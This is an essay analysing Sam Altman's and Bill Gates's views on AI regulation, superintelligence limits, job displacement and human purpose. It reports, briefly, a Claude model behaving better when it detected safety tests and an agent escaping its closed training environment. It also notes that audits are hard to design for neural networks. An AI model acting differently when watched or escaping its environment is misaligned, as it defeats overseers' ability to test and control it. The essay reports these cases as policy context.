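Even willing states would need an audit that works. A nuclear inspector can measure material against a known threshold, such as the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Nobody has a comparable figure for a neural network, and some models, like the Claude model that recognised its own safety tests, behave better when they detect signs of a test. Because weights are easy to copy, a developer could also pass the audit and then retrain the model at another site.

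### From "disastrous" to a limit on superintelligence

Altman's support for compulsory testing did not last. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. Although he had proposed inspections only for far larger systems, he had called mandatory tests before deployment feasible eighteen months earlier, and such tests are a form of approval.

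By September 2026 he had changed direction again. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) describes a series of posts in which he supported Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to "pace the frontier". Altman insisted that pacing did not mean stopping and that OpenAI would begin without waiting for Congress or an antitrust exemption. The company now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe, before any training run that it expects to "significantly increase capability". He admitted that the industry's older safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models and did not cover their development.

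A week later, Altman told the UN Security Council that the two main dangers were losing control of the future to AI and concentrating power in too few hands. Gates had raised the first with him, but Altman hadn't taken it up. He told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies shouldn't train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. Stanciuc reports that he also asked for common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, which is close to the 2023 plan but without the inspectors.

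On 30 November, Altman proposed limits on superintelligence that go further. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and Brockman write that developers should raise the limits only after showing they have adequate safeguards for the next step. They also write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a better model scores lower. Unlike a compute threshold, this measure would also cover a developer who reached the same level with fewer chips. But perplexity, like the scaling laws, doesn't show whether a model can design a virus. The reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's reasoning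 models can also make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary prose.

The more serious gaps are in enforcement. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but not where to set it. The post also doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The plan Altman gave Gates at least specified who would do the checking. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary on the post, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That goes too far, since critics can hold OpenAI to a public commitment, but the post contains no limit that anyone could break today. Amodei's announcement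 the same day was more specific. Landymore reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

### Whose interests the rules would serve

Critics have long suspected that AI companies ask for regulation because it would hurt their competitors. In late October 2023, close to when Gates and Altman were recording, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and the heads of two rival laboratories of "massive corporate lobbying". He feared that the rules would end up banning open models, which anyone can download and modify. (Meta was giving such models away, so LeCun's employer had an interest too.)

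OpenAI replied in 2023 that smaller companies and open-source projects below a high threshold should not need licences or audits. Altman told the Security Council that standards should not entrench the established companies. He and Brockman point out that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was training. They argue that without shared rules, careful companies will fall behind careless ones.

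I think LeCun's charge mostly fails against the plan in the podcast, because inspections at five giant clusters would affect only OpenAI and a few rivals. The better criticism is that a threshold eight years away required nothing of OpenAI in 2023, and supporting it made the company look responsible while its existing products stayed free of inspections. The 2026 commitments are harder to dismiss this way because a pause costs money immediately, but OpenAI still decides when to pause and for how long.

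### Gates changes his mind

Gates's view has changed more than Altman's. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he was already warning about AI in the hands of bad actors. That August he published a long essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*. The abridged version, *Guest essay*, largely drops his old hope that good people with equally powerful systems would contain the bad ones. He writes that attackers are gaining new capabilities faster than defenders can fix the weaknesses, and that nobody has managed to separate the skills needed for an attack from harmless uses; a model that finds a software flaw for a company can also find it for a criminal.

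Gates also now worries about losing control of AI. He told GeekWire that he used to expect the problem "many years from now" but is no longer sure. He cited a podcast interview in which Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, said that developers understand less and less of what happens inside their systems as the systems improve. Gates asked, "What kind of risk have we chosen to run here?"

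Gates, who doubted that countries would cooperate, now wants an international organisation modelled partly on nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the treaties that protect the ozone layer. Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body* gives his reason: countries with good rules of their own "will still be exposed to risks that cross borders". He wants the countries that host the leading developers to start talks now, before competition makes cooperation harder. But in Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he says he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, then adds, "I don't think that's going to happen."

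His most concrete idea avoids the compute problem. He would require any model that can design new molecules to be monitored, regardless of its size or whether it is free, with rules to stop companies from copying the model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. This would cover a system like Evo 2, which Altman's inspectors would miss, but it would be much harder to enforce because a small model can run on hardware that satellites can't detect.

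On 4 December Gates followed the essay with *My open letter to Congress about AI*. Its seven steps cover subjects from jobs to children's chatbots. Stan (2026) reports in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* that they include new powers for regulators and compulsory incident reporting. Fried (2026) reports in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* that companies would have to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models. They could not release sufficiently powerful models in a form that lets users remove the safeguards, which would rule out many open releases.

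In the letter, Gates also endorses the November post by Altman and Brockman. This is a little surprising, because in August he had called the government's voluntary testing programme "so empty" and asked what threshold it was examining and "what is the action taken when you cross that threshold". Altman and Brockman answer neither question in the post. Gates answers the second better in his letter, where he proposes giving federal regulators the power to enforce restrictions, but only within the United States. For the rest of the world, he asks for cooperation on cyber and biological risks, including with China. He wants progress by the time Trump hosts the 2027 summit of the G7, which does not include China.

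## Jobs, the speed of change and human purpose

Altman thinks AI can now do tasks but not jobs. He thinks it will later do more of what people call a job, and that people will "find new jobs and better jobs". In Wallstreetcn's transcript, he sounds confident about all of this but is scared by how fast society will have to adjust.

### Tasks and jobs

A task is a single piece of work, such as writing code to sort a list of customers. A job is a set of tasks, plus the responsibility for choosing between them and answering for the result. Besides writing code, a programmer has to find out what the customer wants, review colleagues' code, attend meetings and fix the website when it breaks at night.

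Altman says that AI can "speed up a programmer 3x". If this applies only to writing code, the job as a whole speeds up much less. Suppose a programmer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code. At triple speed the code takes 5.3 hours, but the other 24 hours of work remain, so the week's work takes 29.3 hours and the programmer is about 1.36 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the programmer would be only about 1.67 times as fast.

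The effect on employment depends on demand. A company that wants the same amount of software as before needs 27% fewer programmers. If lower prices lead customers to order 36% more software, the company needs as many programmers as before. In his August 2026 essay, Gates similarly expects software engineering to lose fewer jobs than other fields, as long as people are still better than AI at parts of it, such as design.

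Altman thinks working faster matters less than what programmers do with the added speed. He says moving from punch cards to modern programming languages let people write kinds of programs they couldn't have written before. He is probably right, but this is hard to measure, because a trial that times people on a set task doesn't capture the projects they would never have started without the added speed.

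### How much faster programmers work

Altman doesn't say how OpenAI arrived at threefold. It was believable for a short exercise. In February 2023 researchers at GitHub and Microsoft published a trial in which programmers built a small web server. Those with GitHub's AI assistant took 71 minutes on average and the rest took 161, a 2.3-fold difference. (GitHub sells the assistant.)

The results were very different for experienced developers working on large projects they knew well. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave 16 of these developers 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%, so impressions of a speed-up are weak evidence that AI saved time.

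That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, including ten from the first. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, though both margins of error include no effect. The most favourable figure within those margins, 38% less time, would make someone 1.6 times as fast.

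METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR also had trouble timing people who ran several AI agents at once, as many programmers now do. A threefold gain may well be true of some programmers today, but it was probably too high as a general figure for 2023. Gates wrote in his 2026 annual letter, according to GeekWire, that AI makes developers "at least twice as efficient".

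### How close AI is to doing a job

Altman describes a series of increasingly capable systems. The first would write a whole program and ask a few questions along the way, which coding agents already do. A later one would start and run a company, and another would discover new physics.

Epoch AI has tested how far this extends to office work by giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It graded the models by the standards it applies to people. In the first round, in October, the leading models scored 65% on average.

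In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

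A score of 82% may overstate how useful the work is. If a report has good charts and the wrong main finding, someone has to redo it, and a worker who can't tell good work from bad needs a supervisor. Altman's distinction between tasks and jobs therefore still holds at Epoch, three years later. It may already be failing in simpler jobs, such as handling the support and sales calls Gates mentions in the interview. These calls are short, similar to one another and easy to hand to a person when something goes wrong.

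### Why speed matters

Altman says that a massive share of jobs can change over a couple of generations and society will absorb it "just fine". A simple example shows why speed matters. Suppose careers last 40 years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age. If employers stop hiring, retirement alone will halve the workforce in 20 years without anyone losing a job. Retirement removes only an eighth of the workforce in five years, so if AI halves the number of jobs in that time, another three-eighths of the original workers have to leave mid-career.

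Farming's share of US employment fell slowly, from about 41% in 1900 to 2% in 2000, largely because farmers' children took other work. Britain's industrialization went less well. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker there rose 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose only 12%, so the transition was not "just fine" for a couple of generations of factory workers.

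Gates's second objection in the essay is that AI can substitute for human thought, whereas the move from farms to offices, which took generations, created work that required it. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this time is "totally different" (*Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit*, 2026).

The objection is strong, but it doesn't prove that jobs will run out. Even if AI is better at everything, it can make economic sense to use limited computing power where AI's lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. Economists call this comparative advantage, but it doesn't guarantee any particular wage. In Gates's example, a $10-an-hour robot replaces a $20-an-hour worker. The worker can compete by accepting less than $10, but as the robot gets cheaper, the most anyone will pay a person for the same work falls too. People would then have jobs, but not the better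 jobs Altman promised.

Altman has since found that the economy changes more slowly than the models improve. In an August 2026 interview, reported by the Chinese business site Huxiu, he said he had expected GPT-4 to change the software industry quickly and had underestimated the inertia of companies and people. As an example, he said he still clicks through his email, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list, even though he has OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The slower pace gives workers some of the time to adapt that he had worried they would lack, though it may not last.

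### The employment evidence

The best-known evidence of harm comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. Their first study, in August 2025, used monthly records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. They found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, where it can do much of the work, relative to less exposed ones. This estimate allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, they put the gap at 19%.

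The 19% figure means that for every 100 of these young people who would have had jobs if their occupations had kept pace with the others, 81 did. It doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs, and some of the gap could come from growth in the less exposed occupations.

The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, also compared occupations by their exposure to AI. It found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. According to Head Topics (2026), a Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

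The Canadian result is a warning that a weak economy, which hurts young applicants everywhere, can look like an effect of AI. But a weak economy doesn't explain why exposed occupations did worse in France and the United States. The French pattern also roughly matches the retirement arithmetic for the early years of a decline, when employers hire fewer beginners and keep existing staff. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but the figures don't yet show the mass unemployment that Gates expects. In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), he said he would stake his reputation on AI being "very bad for the job market". In The Ezra Klein Show's *Bill Gates’s Blunt Warning on A.I* (2026), he predicted mass job loss unless the government acts.

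### Robots

Gates worries that ChatGPT has drawn attention away from blue-collar work. He says the job market could change "pretty rapidly" if someone combines good robot legs, arms and fingers at a reasonable price.

Altman replies that OpenAI started on robots too early. Its researchers were struggling with bad simulators and broken tendons (the cables that move a robot's fingers), which taught them little about machine learning. They decided to build intelligence first and adapt it to bodies later.

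Altman recalls that seven to ten years earlier, most people expected AI to affect blue-collar work first, then white-collar work, and creative work last or never. "Obviously, it's gone exactly the other direction," he says. He attributes this to the fact that language models make things up, which helps in creative work, whereas a robot that moves heavy machinery has to be precise.

That is only part of the reason, since accounting also needs precision and is one of the occupations Gates now worries about. It probably matters more that a person can check a draft and discard a bad one before it does any harm, while a robot's mistake takes effect immediately. Training data also matters, because the internet holds an enormous amount of writing but no comparable record of how hard fingers press on things.

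Altman also makes the old forecasts sound worse than they were. In the best-known one, from 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford did treat creativity as an obstacle to automation. But they also listed finger dexterity and cramped workplaces as obstacles, and they rated a lot of office work as high risk.

The delay may not last much longer. In his essay, Gates expects robots to compete with people on some construction and hospitality tasks by the end of the decade, and says many Americans miss the progress because much of it is happening in China. 龙 reports in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* that Altman expects robots to have their ChatGPT moment in two to three years. If they are right, office workers who lose their jobs to AI can't rely on manual work for long.

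### Malaria and pickleball

Gates says human purpose is the problem that befuddles him most. He gets a lot of excitement from working on malaria and being good at it, and he imagines a machine telling him, "Bill, go play pickleball, I've got malaria eradication." He thinks it is very uncertain whether such a machine will arrive, but that the chance of it within 20 years is "not zero".

His worry can be written as an argument:

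1. People get much of their sense of purpose from being needed for something important.
2. If a machine can do that thing better, nobody needs the person to do it.
3. Machines may come to do every important thing better.
4. So people may lose much of their sense of purpose, even if they have everything else they want.

Altman says this is the most psychologically difficult part of his work, and that building AI "might be the last hard thing I ever do". But he believes people will find new things to do in a post-scarcity world, where goods and expertise are so cheap that shortages no longer shape the economy. "Maybe instead of solving malaria," he says, "you're deciding which galaxy you like."

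Altman gives two reasons. The first is that we will never run out of problems. This doesn't help much, because a machine that is better at fighting malaria will probably be better at the new problems too. The second is that we will never run out of ways to "do things for each other". This is a real objection to the second premise, because sometimes it matters who does a thing. A grandmother wants a visit from her grandson, and a better conversationalist wouldn't replace him. People still pay to watch other people play chess, though computers have beaten the world champion since 1997.

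In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extends the problem from work to hobbies, which could also lose some of their point. If a pill could make you fit and a machine could put a language straight into your brain, you would have no practical reason to exercise or study. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy.

He thinks a good life is still possible there. People would have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they value for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, which are goals they take on to have something to strive for. Golf is an example, since carrying the ball to the hole would be easier but wouldn't be golf. Other purposes come from people and traditions that call for your own effort. If a friend wants you to write the speech for her wedding, a better speech written by a machine wouldn't meet her request.

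This is a better version of Altman's second reply, and it answers the claim that people would have nothing to do. I doubt it would satisfy Gates. He has played pickleball for more than 50 years, so he already knows that games are fun. But malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and a wedding speech matters less than preventing those deaths. Still, he would lose that purpose only because those people would live, so it would be perverse to delay using the machine just so that he could go on feeling useful.

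Studies of unemployment offer some evidence of how bad the loss would feel. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The unemployed had far more time to read but borrowed fewer library books. But they were also poor, which a post-scarcity world is supposed to prevent. A 2014 study by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb gives more reason for hope. Using German survey data, they found that long-term unemployed people became noticeably more satisfied with life when they officially retired, although they still had no job. Part of their earlier unhappiness seems to have come from not doing what others expected of people their age.

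That fits with the interview, where Gates wonders whether a generation that grows up without a scarcity of teachers, doctors and good ideas might work out how to organise society. He says his own mind is too "shaped around scarcity". But society has to reach that abundance first, and neither man says who will own the machines or how people without wages will share in what they produce. Gates takes this up in 2026, writing that a job is how most people pay for the basics, as well as a source of dignity and company.

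### "Unstoppable"

Altman ends his answer by saying that AI is "now an unstoppable technological course" because "the value is too great". Great value gives people a strong reason to build something, but they can still decide against it. Germany, for example, closed its last nuclear power stations in April 2023 although they worked and produced valuable electricity. AI is harder to stop because several companies and countries are competing, and each expects the others to carry on. Stopping it would therefore require them to coordinate, and Altman had proposed a way for countries to do that earlier in the conversation.

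Altman writes quite differently in June 2026. In *Built for broad benefit*, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, say that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed. If people can slow AI and choose what to automate, its course is not unstoppable in any strong sense. Altman could reply that he only meant that someone would build very capable AI, and that people could still choose how to use it. But every employer who can save money by automating faces the same pressure that he thought made the technology unstoppable.

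OpenAI's plans show how hard that line is to maintain. In the same statement, Altman and Pachocki make an automated AI researcher one of the company's three main goals and say that AI may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028. They foresee a long-term role for people in "deciding what is worth doing", but Gates's machine could presumably give better advice on that too. The best answer is that people's right to decide doesn't depend on their skill. A surgeon knows more than the patient about an operation, but the patient still decides whether to have it. This keeps authority with people, but it won't provide many jobs.

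### "Human Reserved" work

Gates now proposes reserving some work for people. He predicts that "we'll set aside certain things for only people to do" (The National, 2026). He calls this work Human Reserved and compares it to a nature reserve, which a society could develop but chooses not to.

He told Axios that some of the reservations would be permanent, and suggested childcare and jury service as examples. Others would protect people who can't realistically change careers. His essay gives the example of a 55-year-old construction worker, and says nobody should expect him to find fulfilment working in an elder care home. In education and health care, people would stay in charge and use AI to do more.

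These two kinds of reservation affect purpose differently. No one wants a robot to tell them that they have an incurable disease, so the doctor who gives them the news is needed in the sense that Gates fears losing. The construction worker would know that a robot could do his job if the law allowed it. He would keep his wage, colleagues and routine, which are worth a lot, but he wouldn't be needed in that sense.

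Axios lists the practical objections, including who would choose the jobs, how to stop companies from cheating and what happens when foreign competitors automate. Foreign competition is a serious problem for anything a country can import. New Jersey has banned drivers from pumping their own petrol since 1949, and the attendants still have jobs, partly because drivers can't import that service. A factory that has to employ people could lose its customers to a foreign one that doesn't. Gates has tried to work out what share of jobs a country could save this way, and even "in a very extreme form" he can't get past 40% at the start.

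### Taxing tokens and robots

Gates would also tax robots and AI tokens. He has been suggesting a robot tax for nearly a decade, according to Axios. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) describes the problem he wants to address as a loophole. An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually deduct the whole cost of a robot immediately. The US tax system does favour machines over workers. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that US taxes came to more than 25% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software.

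A modest tax wouldn't save many of the jobs Gates describes, though. A 10% tax on his $10-an-hour robot would raise its cost to $11, while the worker still costs $20. The tax would have to be at least 100% to close the gap. Gates makes only the more realistic claim that a tax would slow the change "a little" and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net.

Tokens are also a strange thing to tax, because the number an AI uses has little to do with whether it replaces a worker. Suppose the rate is $1 per million tokens and an AI that has replaced a support worker uses 5,000 tokens to handle a call. The tax on that call would be half a cent. The tax on Claude's failed summer attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, which replaced nobody, would have been $31. Gates says the tax should spare purely beneficial uses such as cheaper medicine and education, but officials would then have to decide which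 uses qualify, and companies would have a strong incentive to claim that theirs do.

The economist Lawrence Summers asked in 2017 why anyone would single out robots when word processors and airport check-in kiosks save labour too. Gates says critics who call the tax inefficient ignore the wider value of work, and that a society made richer by AI can afford some inefficiency. He has some support from Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles. In their model of the American economy, the best policy is to tax robots while workers too old to retrain are still in the labour force, and then drop the tax. That would help the 55-year-old construction worker but not a 22-year-old who can't get a first job. Gates told Axios that the change to the tax system would be "greater than any in my lifetime", at a time when politics is more polarised than he has ever known it.
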